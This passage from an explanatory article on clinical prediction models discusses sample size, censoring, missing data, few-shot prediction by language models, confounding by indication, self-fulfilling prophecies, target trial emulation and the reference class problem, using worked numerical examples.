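|---|---|---|
| Average width of the 95% interval for one woman's risk | 23 points | 14 points |
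| Widest interval | 49 points | 32 points |
| Average chance that a woman with a true risk of up to 30% lands on the wrong side of a 20% threshold | 18% | 12% |

A doctor might consider chemotherapy for women above the threshold. With the minimum recommended sample size, nearly one in five of the lower-risk women would get an estimate on the wrong side of it.

These figures are probably optimistic. They assume the analyst has chosen the right features and form of model, and Riley and colleagues expect decision trees to need much more data. The calculation also relies on a large-sample approximation. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* notes that such approximations work best when there are many events, and recommends checking them by simulation.

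Barreñada and colleagues got a similar result by training many models in their study of ovarian tumours. The minimum sample for their preferred model was 359 patients. When they trained the same model on different samples of 400 patients, the middle 95% of risk estimates for one patient spanned 22 percentage points on average. About 6% of the models disagreed with the majority about whether a patient's risk reached 10%, a common threshold for surgery. With 10,000 training patients, that share fell to 1%. But when the researchers also varied the statistical method, the definitions and the hospital, the share was 12% with 400 patients and still 11% with 10,000.

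### Refitting a model on resampled patients

A team with only one dataset can use a method called the bootstrap to estimate how unstable its predictions are. The analyst draws patients at random from the dataset, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new dataset is as large as the original. Some patients appear twice or more, and about 37% don't appear at all. The analyst refits the model on the new dataset, records the predicted risk for a particular patient, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of that patient's predictions approximates how much the prediction would have varied if the study had recruited different people.

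*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) examines two models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack. One was fitted to all 40,830 patients in a large trial, of whom 2,851 died, and the other to a random 500 of them, of whom 35 died. Both were regression models with eight predictors and a penalty against overfitting. The researchers refitted each model 10,000 times.

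For one patient, the small model gave a 24% risk of death, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 58%. But the same 500 patients are enough to estimate the average risk of 7% to within about 2 percentage points.

An interval that wide is roughly what a doctor would get by following 11 similar patients and counting the deaths. The other 489 patients add little to this prediction, even though the model uses all of them. Barreñada and colleagues mention a proposal that a model should give no estimate when the effective sample size is below 10. This patient's, at about 11, is just above that threshold.

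Instability can also shift the estimate itself. In another example from Riley and colleagues, a man wants a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer is at least 5%. The fitted formula gives a risk of 5.1%, but the average over the refitted models is 4.7%. Both estimates are close to his threshold, but they lead to opposite decisions.

Few published calculators show this kind of uncertainty. CRASH, a calculator for patients with brain injuries, does show it, giving a hypothetical 54-year-old a 59% risk of death or severe disability with an interval from 48% to 69%. A member of a patient group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, told the researchers about a consultant's estimate of a 70% chance of survival. The member later wondered how reliable that figure was and thought an interval might have changed the treatment. Riley and colleagues want developers to calculate these intervals routinely, but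 don't think doctors should always give them to patients.

The bootstrap can't reveal bias in the original records, because it resamples those records as they are and repeats the bias in every sample.

### Patients who leave because they are dying

Most survival methods assume that patients who leave follow-up face the same later risk as similar patients who stay. This is usually reasonable when follow-up ends because the study closes, but less so when patients stop attending appointments.

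Suppose 100 patients start treatment and 20 die in the first year. Of the 80 still alive, 32 will die in the second year, so true two-year survival is 48%. At the end of the first year, 20 of the 80 leave follow-up. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of two-year survival depends on which 20 patients leave.

| Who leaves after one year | Second-year deaths among the 60 who stay | Estimated two-year survival |
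|---|---|---|
| 20 typical patients, who move house | 24 | 48% |
| 20 dying patients, who enter a hospice elsewhere | 12 | 64% |
| 20 patients who feel well and will survive the year | 32 | 37% |

When the dying patients leave the study, 48 of the remaining 60 survive the second year, and the estimated two-year survival is 0.80 × 0.80 = 64%. A dataset of 100,000 patients would give the same wrong estimate, but it would look more certain because the margin of error would be only a fraction of a percentage point.

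Testing the model on other patients from the same hospital wouldn't reveal the error either. The dying patients in the test set leave too, so an analyst who corrects for censoring in the usual way would estimate 64% survival and conclude that the model is well calibrated.

The records alone can't show which row of the table applies. In the hospice example, they contain 20 deaths in the first year, 20 patients last seen alive at one year, 12 deaths in the second year and 48 patients alive at two years. If the 20 who left had the same 20% second-year risk as those who stayed, 16 of them survived and true two-year survival is 64%. If all 20 died, it is 48%, and if all 20 lived, it is 68%. The records are identical in all three cases, so no statistical test or neural network can use them to determine which case is true.

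### What weighting and sensitivity analysis can do

Researchers can check the records to see whether patients with certain features drop out of follow-up more often. If they do, weighting can correct for it by counting each patient who stays as more than one person, to stand in for similar patients who left.

Suppose the hospital recorded which of the 80 patients were frail at the end of the first year. Thirty were frail and 50 were fit, and all 20 who left were frail. Among those who stayed, 2 of the 10 frail patients and 42 of the 50 fit patients survived the second year. An estimate that ignores frailty puts second-year survival at 44 out of 60, which, combined with first-year survival, gives a two-year survival of 59%.

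A frail patient's chance of staying in follow-up was 10/30, so each one who stayed gets a weight of 3. The two frail survivors now count as six, which makes 48 survivors out of 100, or a two-year survival of 48%. This estimate is correct if the frail patients who left died at the same rate as those who stayed. If 19 of the 20 who left died, true survival is 45%, and weighting has removed most, but not all, of the error.

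Weighting works only if the hospital recorded whatever made patients leave and some patients of each kind stayed. If only one of the 30 frail patients had stayed, the estimate would have counted that person as 30 and depended heavily on whether that one patient lived.

A sensitivity analysis deals with what the hospital didn't record. The analyst assumes that the hazard of the patients who left was some multiple of the hazard of those who stayed, and recalculates survival for a range of multiples. In the hospice example, without any information about frailty, the results are:

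| Hazard of those who left, compared with those who stayed | Two-year survival |
|---|---|
| The same | 64% |
| 2 times | 61% |
| 5 times | 55% |
| So high that all of them died | 48% |

The data can't determine which multiple is right, but the table shows how much it affects the estimate of two-year survival. More than half of the patients survived two years unless the hazard of those who left was over 10 times that of those who stayed. So large a difference would be implausible for people who left because they moved house, but not for people who entered a hospice.

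Finding out what happened to them is better still. A hospital may be able to match its patients with a national death register and replace the assumption with the actual dates of death.

### Hiding which patients were censored

When Böhm and colleagues removed the information about which patients were censored from SurvPFN's input, the model still ranked patients almost as well but gave worse probabilities. The table shows the difference, averaged over the 22 datasets, for the main version of the model. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

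| | With censoring marked | With censoring hidden |
|---|---|---|
| C-index (higher is better) | 0.665 | 0.658 |
| Integrated Brier score (lower is better) | 0.178 | 0.212 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 10 points | 18 points |

The calibration error nearly doubled on average, and on one dataset it rose from 11 points to 41. The model can learn from the simulations roughly how much censoring to expect, but the amount varies greatly between datasets. Planned follow-up in the simulations covered between 15% and 95% of deaths. Without the marks, a table in which most patients died can look much like one in which most were still alive at last contact.

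A developer who checked only the C-index could therefore have ignored censoring completely and barely noticed.

The experiment doesn't test what happens when patients leave the study because they are dying. In all of SurvPFN's simulations, patients left for reasons unrelated to their prognosis. Böhm and colleagues use weights in training, which they describe as a correction for censoring that depends on prognosis. But they calculate the weights from a single curve for each dataset, so a frail patient and a fit patient who die at the same time get the same weight. These weights can't correct for frail patients leaving more often.

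### Missing measurements

Patients who stay in a study until the end can still have gaps in their records. The simplest response is to leave out anyone with a missing value, but this can discard a large share of the deaths. Suppose each of the five features in the breast cancer model is missing for 10% of women, independently of the others. Only 59% of the women would have complete records, leaving about 74 of the 126 recurrences. *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations* (2026) addresses this by accounting for missing data when planning a study.

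The usual alternative is imputation, which replaces each missing value with one predicted from the patient's other measurements. In Barreñada and colleagues' ovarian tumour data, 31% of patients had no result for CA125, a substance whose level in the blood is raised by some tumours. Whether a patient had a result was related to how the tumour looked on ultrasound, so the researchers predicted the missing values from the ultrasound findings and the patient's age.

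This works if patients with and without a result have similar CA125 levels after accounting for their other measurements. If doctors order the test because of a worry they don't write down, the untested patients probably have lower levels than the model predicts. Researchers can't tell from the records whether this happened, for the same reason that they can't tell whether a patient left because they were dying.

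An imputed value is a guess, so an analyst who treats it as a real measurement will get confidence intervals that are too narrow. Multiple imputation avoids this by filling in each missing value several times with different plausible values, refitting the model each time and widening the intervals to account for the variation between the results.

### Rare diseases and models that need only tens of patients

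A hospital may see only a few dozen patients with a rare disease, and only a handful of deaths among them. Several developers argue that pretrained models can work with so few cases because they have already learned most of what the task requires from other data.

The best evidence for this comes from Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*. They gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B prompts containing the records and outcomes of 10, 20 or 50 patients, and asked each model to predict one of three outcomes for another patient: death from sepsis within 30 days, the spread of stomach cancer to the lymph nodes, or the type of acute leukaemia. All three datasets appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised them.

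With 10 example patients, the language models ranked new patients about as well as conventional methods did with 50. Their advantage over every conventional method was statistically significant in all three tasks with 10 examples and in two of them with 20. The conventional methods included TabPFN and TabICL, which are pretrained on artificial tables.

The language models' skill probably came mainly from medical knowledge in their training text, rather than from the 10 example patients. In the sepsis task, those patients included only one or two deaths, far too few to learn the effects of 20 features. When Bigan and Dufour replaced the names of the features and outcomes with codes and rescaled the numbers, the language models did no better than the conventional methods. Their results also varied much less with the choice of example patients. The study has no results without examples, so it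 doesn't show how much the 10 patients added.

Medical knowledge is a legitimate advantage, but it is likely to be most limited for rare diseases, as with zero-shot estimates. All three of these tasks concern diseases with a large literature.

The probabilities were much worse than the rankings. Before correction, they clustered near 0 and 1 and had very high Brier scores. Recalibration brought the scores to about the level of the best conventional methods, but the calibration curves differed substantially between training sets, as expected when a correction for sepsis deaths is based on only one or two deaths. All outcomes were yes or no with complete follow-up, so the study did not test censoring or survival curves. Both models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

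Bigan and Dufour disclose that they hold shares in TinyPred, a company that develops predictive models and would benefit from demand for this approach. This isn't a reason to dismiss the results, but a test by an independent team would carry more weight.

Böhm and colleagues similarly claim that SurvPFN's versions mostly beat the tuned alternatives on the smallest datasets. On one of these, with 26 ovarian cancer patients, the main version had a C-index of 0.716 and the Cox model had 0.688. The standard deviation between test folds was about 0.28 for both, because each fold had only five or six patients. The difference is far too small to support the claim. Two of the four researchers list an affiliation with Prior Labs, a company that develops pretrained models for tables.

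Even if a model can learn from only 10 patients, checking whether its probabilities are right takes many more. Bigan and Dufour used 400 test patients for each task, and they acknowledge that a team with only 20 patients could hardly set any aside for testing. With 26 fully followed patients and a survival rate of 60%, a hospital could check a model's average prediction only to within about 19 percentage points. Bigan and Dufour suggest that hospitals share such models so that others can test them on their own patients. For a rare disease, a useful test may require data on deaths from several countries.

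## Treatment effects and other confounding in outcome records

Even records with thousands of deaths and complete follow-up can give a wrong estimate of a treatment's effect, because doctors don't assign treatments at random. They tend to give the strongest treatments to the patients they worry about most, many of whom would have a high risk of dying under any treatment.

Confounding occurs when a third factor influences both a treatment and the outcome, so that the factor's effect is mixed with the treatment's. When that factor is the reason for giving the treatment, such as the severity of the disease, statisticians call it confounding by indication.

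### An effective treatment that looks harmful

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with a severe form of a disease and 1,000 with a mild form. Without treatment, 40% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones die within a year. Treatment halves both risks, to 20% and 5%. Doctors treat 90% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones.

| | Treated patients | Deaths | Untreated patients | Deaths |
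|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 900 | 180 (20%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 185 (18.5%) | 1,000 | 130 (13%) |

The treatment halves every patient's risk of death, yet 18.5% of treated patients die, compared with 13% of untreated patients. This is because 90% of the treated patients have the severe form of the disease, while only 10% of the untreated patients do.

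If the records include severity, an analyst can compare treated and untreated patients within each row and find the true effect. With the two rows weighted equally, 12.5% of all patients would have died if everyone had received the treatment, and 25% if nobody had. If the records don't include severity, a model can only learn that treatment goes with a higher risk, and adding more patients wouldn't correct this.

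Hospitals often record severity imperfectly. If a diagnosis code is right for 80% of severe patients and 80% of mild ones, adjusting for the code gives mortality of 17.5% with treatment and 15.0% without. That removes more than half the gap, but the treatment still looks harmful.

The same problem affects PREDICT, a model of the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a woman who smokes, takes blood pressure medication and has a systolic pressure of 120. Her estimated risk is 11%, but it falls to 8% when the medication entry is changed to "no".

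She would be unwise to stop taking her tablets. Doctors probably prescribed such tablets to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises the risk but isn't one of the model's inputs. A reading of 120 also means something different in a person who needs medication to reach it.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s project that tested machine learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes.

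Another method in the project produced rules that people could read, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, the project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real when the researchers asked them about it. They regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, so hospitals would have admitted these patients immediately, often to intensive care, and the extra care had lowered their risk of dying.

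This could happen in the hospital example if treatment cut the severe patients' risk to 5% instead of 20%. The average risk for all severe patients would then be 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%, while the average for mild patients would still be 9.5%. A model that predicted from severity alone would rank the severe patients as safer, and a hospital that followed it would send them home.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. Its model gives each feature its own visible curve. The model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression and a random forest, and it too linked asthma to a lower risk of death. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the researchers suspect also lead to earlier or more aggressive care.

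The logistic regression in the original project had learned the same thing about asthma as the neural networks, but people could see its weight for asthma and change it. The team decided against using the neural networks on patients because it couldn't tell what else they had learned. For instance, pregnant women might also have received more intensive care and so appeared to be at low risk.

But the records can't supply the right weight for asthma. Setting it to zero treats asthma as harmless, which is probably still too optimistic. Deleting asthma from the inputs of a more flexible model may not help much, because the model could recover some of that information from wheezing or chronic lung disease. The dataset's 46 features don't include admission to intensive care, so the explanation rests on the doctors' knowledge of how hospitals treated these patients.

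### Doctors' judgement as a predictor

Doctors' decisions can also make a model look more useful than it is. A doctor who suspects that a patient is getting worse orders more tests, and a model can learn to treat the order as a warning sign. Its prediction then partly repeats what the doctor already suspects, even though the model uses only information available at the time of the prediction.

Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) report in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals used to detect life-threatening reactions to infection, had an AUC of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Without the predictions made after the first sign that doctors were planning treatment, its AUC was 0.47, no better than guessing.

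An updated version's performance fell much less. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the evaluation, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when researchers ended the evaluation at the first relevant test or antibiotic order. Yang and colleagues caution that such a cut-off also changes which patients and predictions are included, so the drop is not an exact measure of how much doctors' judgement contributed. The size of the problem differed between the two versions, so it has to be measured for each model.

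### Predictions that bring about their own outcome

Suppose 100 patients are in a coma after cardiac arrest, and all have a scan result that doctors regard as hopeless. Ten of them would wake up if intensive care continued. If doctors withdraw life support from all 100, they all die, and the records contain no recoveries. A model trained on those records would predict a 0% chance of recovery for patients with that scan result. Doctors who followed the model would withdraw life support from the next such patient, and that patient's death would seem to confirm the prediction.

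Most deaths in hospital after cardiac arrest follow a decision to withdraw life support or otherwise limit treatment. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 comatose patients at one American centre. Of these, 620 woke up and left hospital alive, and 340 were brain-dead or left hospital still unresponsive. The other 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or died from organ failure or another arrest when doctors might have limited treatment. Nobody knows how many of them would have recovered with full treatment, so the true recovery rate could be anywhere from 26% (if none would have) to 86% (if all would have).

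To narrow this range, 38 specialists reviewed the 1,431 cases in small groups. Each specialist estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

| Chance of recovery | Cases where at least one specialist put it that high |
|---|---|
| 1% or more | 64% |
| 5% or more | 31% |
| 10% or more | 14% |

The specialists' typical estimate of the chance of recovery was below 1%, so most of these patients would probably have died or remained unconscious anyway. But the specialists disagreed about whether the chance reached 1% in nearly half of cases, and they all agreed that it did in only 16%. Nobody can check these estimates. They may also be biased, because the specialists knew that the patients had died and had gained their experience in hospitals where doctors withdraw care.

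The best evidence against a large bias comes from places where doctors continued treatment. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 patients in eight German hospitals who were still in a coma after three days and had at least four weeks of continued care. It checked for four signs of severe brain damage: absent eye reflexes, certain brain-wave patterns, missing responses to nerve stimulation and a high level of a protein released by injured nerve cells. Sixteen patients had two or more of these signs at their last tests within 14 days, and none of them had a good outcome a year later. Two larger studies, from South Korea and Italy, also found no good outcomes among patients who had two signs and whose doctors hadn't withdrawn care.

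These results make it unlikely that the signs predict poor outcomes only because doctors act on them. Sixteen patients are too few to establish this on their own, because the true rate of good outcomes could still be as high as about 17%. Timing also matters, because one of the 15 patients with two or more signs in the first week had a good outcome, and doctors commonly withdraw care between days 3 and 10. The signs also identified only about a quarter of the patients who had poor outcomes, so they are little help in the uncertain cases, where doctors and families most want a prediction.

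*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. That would weaken the loop, but it would mostly reduce the weight given to the sickest patients. Elmer and colleagues warn that leaving these patients out makes the remaining ones unrepresentative. In the example of the 100 scans, excluding them would leave no patients to train on.

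The loop can also hide medical progress. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. If the model puts people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant below 10%, they no longer get ECMO. If the machines then improve enough to save many of these patients, the hospital's records won't reflect it, because none of them will have been treated with ECMO.

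### Accuracy after a model changes treatment

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a hospital can't rely on a fall in accuracy to reveal that a model is harmful. In the paper's example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It starts using a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and it treats only the patients with the better prognosis, whose tumours grow slowly. The hospital therefore withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, which respond better to it.

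The table adds invented numbers to this example, with equally many patients in each group.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |

Using the model halved survival in one group without helping the other, yet its AUC improved. Withholding an effective treatment from the group with the worse prognosis widened the survival gap between the groups, so tumour growth predicted survival better.

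A beneficial model can appear to get worse. Suppose the hospital had treated nobody, and 40% of severe patients and 10% of mild patients had died. If a model then leads doctors to treat the severe patients, their risk falls to 20%, and the AUC drops from 0.70 to 0.60 because the two groups' risks are now closer. An administrator who saw only the AUC might withdraw a model that was saving lives.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, it hasn't changed anyone's outcome. Either treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients in whom the change made no difference. In the example, the model predicted a 40% risk for severe patients. Once treatment prompted by the model reduces that risk to 20%, the prediction is too high.

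The proofs cover a simple case with one yes-or-no feature, one treatment and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. Real models use many features, and real hospitals treat some patients of each kind but not others. The researchers leave those cases to later work, so the result about calibration shouldn't be applied mechanically to a model with 20 inputs. Simulations in the same simple setting showed that a harmful model's AUC can stay the same or rise, sometimes by more than 0.1, with ordinary treatment effects. Regulators' guidance in the US and Europe still focuses mostly on monitoring predictive performance.

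### Time that patients had to survive

Immortal time bias arises when an analyst groups patients by a later event that they had to survive long enough to experience. Suppose 1,000 patients leave hospital and 200 die in the first six months. Half of the 800 survivors then start taking a drug that does nothing, and 20% of each half die in the next six months.

Of the 400 patients who ever took the drug, 80 (20%) died within the year, compared with 280 (47%) of the 600 who never took it. The drug has no effect, but it seems to more than halve the risk of death because everyone who died before six months, when treatment began, counts as a non-user. When the comparison includes only patients alive at six months, the death rate over the rest of the year is 20% in both groups.

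The same problem can affect a predictor. Goetze and colleagues found that a patient's best score on a coma scale within 14 days improved their predictions, but patients who live longer have more chances to reach a high score. The association was almost unchanged when they repeated the analysis with only patients who survived at least 14 days, so survival time doesn't explain the result.

### Patients missing from the data

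Selection bias can arise when the reason a patient is in the data is related to the outcome. The Kidney Failure Risk Equation, for example, requires a urine test for the protein albumin. Delord (2026), in *Selection and Collider Restriction Bias Due to Predictor Availability in Prognostic Models*, cites a review of more than 3 million patients with chronic kidney disease, in which 81% had the standard blood test of kidney function but only 47% had the urine test. Doctors are more likely to order the urine test when blood test results are getting worse or when they are worried for other reasons, such as diabetes.

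Patients with both tests are a sicker group, and a model trained only on them may also distort the effects of the predictors. Those with good blood results are in the data mostly because something else worried the doctor, so a good result looks less reassuring than it is. Delord explains how this bias could arise but doesn't measure it.

Some patients are missing from outcome records because of their prognosis. *Validation and comparison of two prearrest prediction scores* notes that studies of survival after cardiac arrest in hospital leave out patients with an order not to attempt resuscitation, who are presumably older and frailer. Survival estimates from the remaining patients may therefore be too high for frail patients who are deciding whether to have such an order. In a review cited by van Geloven and colleagues, all 58 studies of prognosis with ECMO included only patients who had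 received it, although the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

Outcomes can be missing too. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) deals with outcomes that doctors observe only in patients they chose to test, monitor or treat. Testing a model on those patients may not show how well it works for the rest.

### When predicting under current care is enough

A developer could object that a prediction model doesn't have to explain why patients die. If it only has to predict what will happen under current care, confounding isn't an error to remove.

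Predictions that include the effect of usual treatment are correct for some uses. At the hospital with 2,000 patients, a model given only severity would predict a 22% risk of death for severe patients (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 40%) and 9.5% for mild ones. Both figures are right for patients who will get the usual mix of treatment, and removing the effect of treatment would make them wrong. The hospital could use them to plan hospice places, and a family could use them to prepare.

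Caruana (2022) makes the same point about pneumonia in slides for a talk. The original model, including the low risk it predicts for patients with asthma, is correct for an insurer, who needs to know how many patients will die under usual care. But it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose a treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues likewise accept care planning and psychological support as suitable uses for ordinary prediction models.

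The 22% is no longer right once someone uses it to decide who gets treatment. Suppose the hospital wants to spare low-risk patients the side effects, so it treats only those with a predicted risk above 25%. Nobody qualifies, and deaths rise from 315 to 500 among the 2,000 patients, although both predictions were exactly right and would have passed a calibration test on past records. As *From algorithms to action* (2022) points out, such predictions assume a fixed treatment policy, and individualising treatment changes that policy.

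A severe patient's risk is 40% without treatment and 20% with it, so the 22% also understates the risk without treatment. Training a model only on untreated patients doesn't generally solve this problem. If this hospital hadn't recorded severity, such a model would predict a 13% risk without treatment, when the true average is 25%.

British doctors use QRISK3 to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease and help decide whether to prescribe statins. Its developers did not account for statins that people started during follow-up. A person's estimated risk may therefore be low partly because similar people later took the drug that the doctor is now considering.

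Even when nobody acts on the prediction, "current care" means the care patients received when the data were collected, which may differ from care today or at another hospital.

### Predictions under a stated treatment

A prediction under a stated treatment gives a separate risk for each option, such as 20% with treatment and 40% without. Randomised trials are the most reliable source of these estimates. If the hospital had assigned treatment to its 2,000 patients by coin toss, each group would have had about 500 severe and 500 mild patients. About 12.5% of the treated group and 25% of the untreated group would have died, and the difference is the true average effect. The analyst wouldn't need to know which patients were severe, because random assignment would have balanced severity and every other patient characteristic, recorded or not.

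To predict risk for patients with severe disease, the trial also has to record severity and include enough of them. Van Geloven and colleagues note that trials are often small and have strict entry rules, so a frail or elderly patient who wants a prediction may not resemble any of the participants.

Trials are also useful for testing a model meant to predict risk without treatment. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) explains that the untreated group gives an unbiased test. If the model correctly predicts 40% for severe patients, 40% of those in the untreated group will die. Mixing the two groups would give 30%, and the model would wrongly appear too pessimistic. Mixing can even make the worse of two models look better. To avoid wasting the treated patients' data, the paper proposes a way to weight it that removes the bias.

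Without a trial, researchers can try to imitate one using existing records, a method called target trial emulation. They write down the trial they would have liked to run, including who could enter, which treatments to compare and when follow-up would start. They then find patients in the records who fit and start follow-up for everyone at the treatment decision, which prevents immortal time bias. Finally, they adjust for recorded differences between the treatment groups.

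One way to adjust is to weight each patient by 1 divided by the probability of the treatment they received. At the hospital, severe patients had a 90% chance of treatment and mild patients 10%, so each treated severe patient counts as 1/0.9 patients and each treated mild patient as 1/0.1. The 180 severe and 5 mild treated patients who died then count as 180/0.9 + 5/0.1 = 250 deaths out of a weighted total of 2,000 patients, or 12.5%. The same method gives 25% for untreated patients, and both figures match the trial.

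Another method, the g-formula, uses fitted models to simulate what would have happened to the same patients under a chosen treatment. Zugna, Destefanis and colleagues (2026) used it in *Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario* to measure how much treatment affects a real prognostic model. They had complete records for 710 men diagnosed with prostate cancer in Turin, 302 of whom had their prostate removed within six months. They fitted one model of the five-year risk of metastasis to these records and another to simulated records in which nobody had the operation.

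The two models differed only slightly. The AUC in the simulated records was 0.83 for the ordinary model and 0.84 for the adjusted one, and 11.6% of the men moved to a different risk band, with bands mostly 5 percentage points wide. The researchers expect larger differences for treatments with a stronger effect on the outcome. Only 48 men developed metastases, so the study couldn't estimate the effect of surgery precisely. The reported uncertainty in the models' performance also doesn't include the uncertainty in the simulation.

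Men who had surgery had a 61% lower hazard of dying from causes other than prostate cancer, even after the researchers adjusted for age, other illnesses and social deprivation. Removing a prostate is unlikely to prevent that many deaths from other causes. Surgeons probably chose men who were healthier in ways the records didn't capture, so the adjustment may not have removed all the confounding. As a result, the simulation without surgery gave 53% of the men a higher risk of death from other causes, although cancelling their operations probably wouldn't have raised that risk.

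Specifying a treatment doesn't have to make predictions much less accurate. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) describes a model that handles several preventive treatments at once. It was slightly less well calibrated than simpler versions, but combining an ordinary prediction model with a separate model of the treatments reduced the average calibration error from 0.5 to 0.1 percentage points.

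### The assumption that records cannot test

All the methods that use ordinary records assume that among patients with the same recorded features, the choice of treatment had nothing to do with their prognosis. The records can't confirm this. A second hospital could have 2,000 equally ill patients and a treatment that raises the risk of death from 13% to 18.5%. If neither hospital records severity, their data are identical, with 185 deaths among 1,000 treated patients and 130 among 1,000 untreated ones. As with patients who leave follow-up, the data can't show that the treatment prevents deaths at the first hospital but causes them at the second.

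Researchers can sometimes show that the assumption is wrong, as when prostate surgery appeared to have an implausible effect on deaths from other causes. Passing such a check doesn't prove the assumption right. A sensitivity analysis can show how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to change the conclusion.

The records must also contain patients of each kind who received each treatment. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* gives the example of a hospital that doesn't treat tumours in a certain part of the throat, so a model built there has no basis for predictions about them. Similarly, if every pneumonia patient with asthma went straight to intensive care, the records would contain nothing about how such patients do at home. A model could only estimate their outcomes at home by extrapolating from other patients.

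Testing whether using a model improves survival is easier than testing whether its predictions about treatment are right. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly gives some doctors or hospitals access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of doctors or hospitals without access. Comparing deaths before and after a hospital introduces the model is cheaper, but other treatments may have changed over the same period.

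## What a survival probability for one patient can mean

Suppose a model avoids all the problems described so far. It was developed from data with thousands of deaths, complete follow-up and randomly assigned treatment, and it gives a patient a 60% chance of surviving five years. It is still not obvious what the 60% describes, or in what sense it could be wrong.

### One patient, many groups

Suppose the patient is 78 and has a small tumour, and the hospital has records of 2,000 earlier patients with the same disease.

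| Group the patient belongs to | Patients | Alive after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with the disease | 2,000 | 60% |
| Over 75 | 200 | 45% |
| Small tumour | 100 | 75% |
| Over 75 with a small tumour | 4 | 3 of 4 |

All the figures are correct, and the patient belongs to every group. We can't determine from the records alone which figure is the patient's chance. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, Stern (2010) traces it to the logician John Venn, who wrote about it in 1866, and argues that medical researchers have rarely considered it.

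The philosopher Hans Reichenbach suggested using the narrowest group with reliable data. That rules out the group of four, because three survivors out of four would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. But it doesn't help us choose between the over-75s and the people with small tumours, since neither group contains the other. A group of people who match the patient in every respect would contain only the patient, so, as *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out, the data could contain at most one outcome.

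A Cox model gives a single answer only by assuming that age and tumour size each multiply the hazard by the same amount in everyone, and four patients are too few to test this assumption. Devanesan (2023) gives a similar example in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, where a patient takes two drugs. Their effects might add up, cancel out or cause harm together, and studies of each drug alone can't show which. Machine learning doesn't avoid the problem either. Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that training a model amounts to finding groups of similar people automatically.

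*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem", because we can choose a prediction method that is calibrated on the groups we care about. This is good advice for the groups, but it barely narrows down the 78-year-old's chance. If a model's predictions for the four patients in the last row rose from 40% to 80%, its average prediction would rise by only 0.8 percentage points for the over-75s and 1.6 for people with small tumours. A calibration check on those two groups would probably miss the change.

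### Whether "60%" can be wrong

When doctors say a patient has a 60% chance of surviving five years, they usually mean that about 60 of every 100 people like the patient will be alive by then. This frequency can be wrong, since the true rate in the group might be 50%, but the patient's own death wouldn't show that. Richard von Mises, who built a theory of probability on frequencies, called giving an individual any particular risk "total nonsense", according to Stern.

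The 60% could instead be a degree of belief, which philosophers often explain through betting. A doctor who is 60% sure that the patient will survive would pay up to 60p for a ticket worth £1 if the patient survives. This belief can be inconsistent with the doctor's other beliefs, although it can't be wrong in the way a measurement can. For example, a doctor who would also pay 50p for a ticket worth £1 if the patient dies would spend £1.10 on two tickets that together pay £1 whether the patient survives or not.

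A reasonable belief has to fit the evidence as well as be consistent. As Devanesan notes, someone could consistently be 99% sure that the sun will explode tomorrow. A doctor's evidence consists of survival rates in different groups, so the reference class problem comes back. Devanesan raises this objection against the philosopher Jonathan Fuller, who had recommended the belief reading for medicine partly because it leaves room for clinical judgement.

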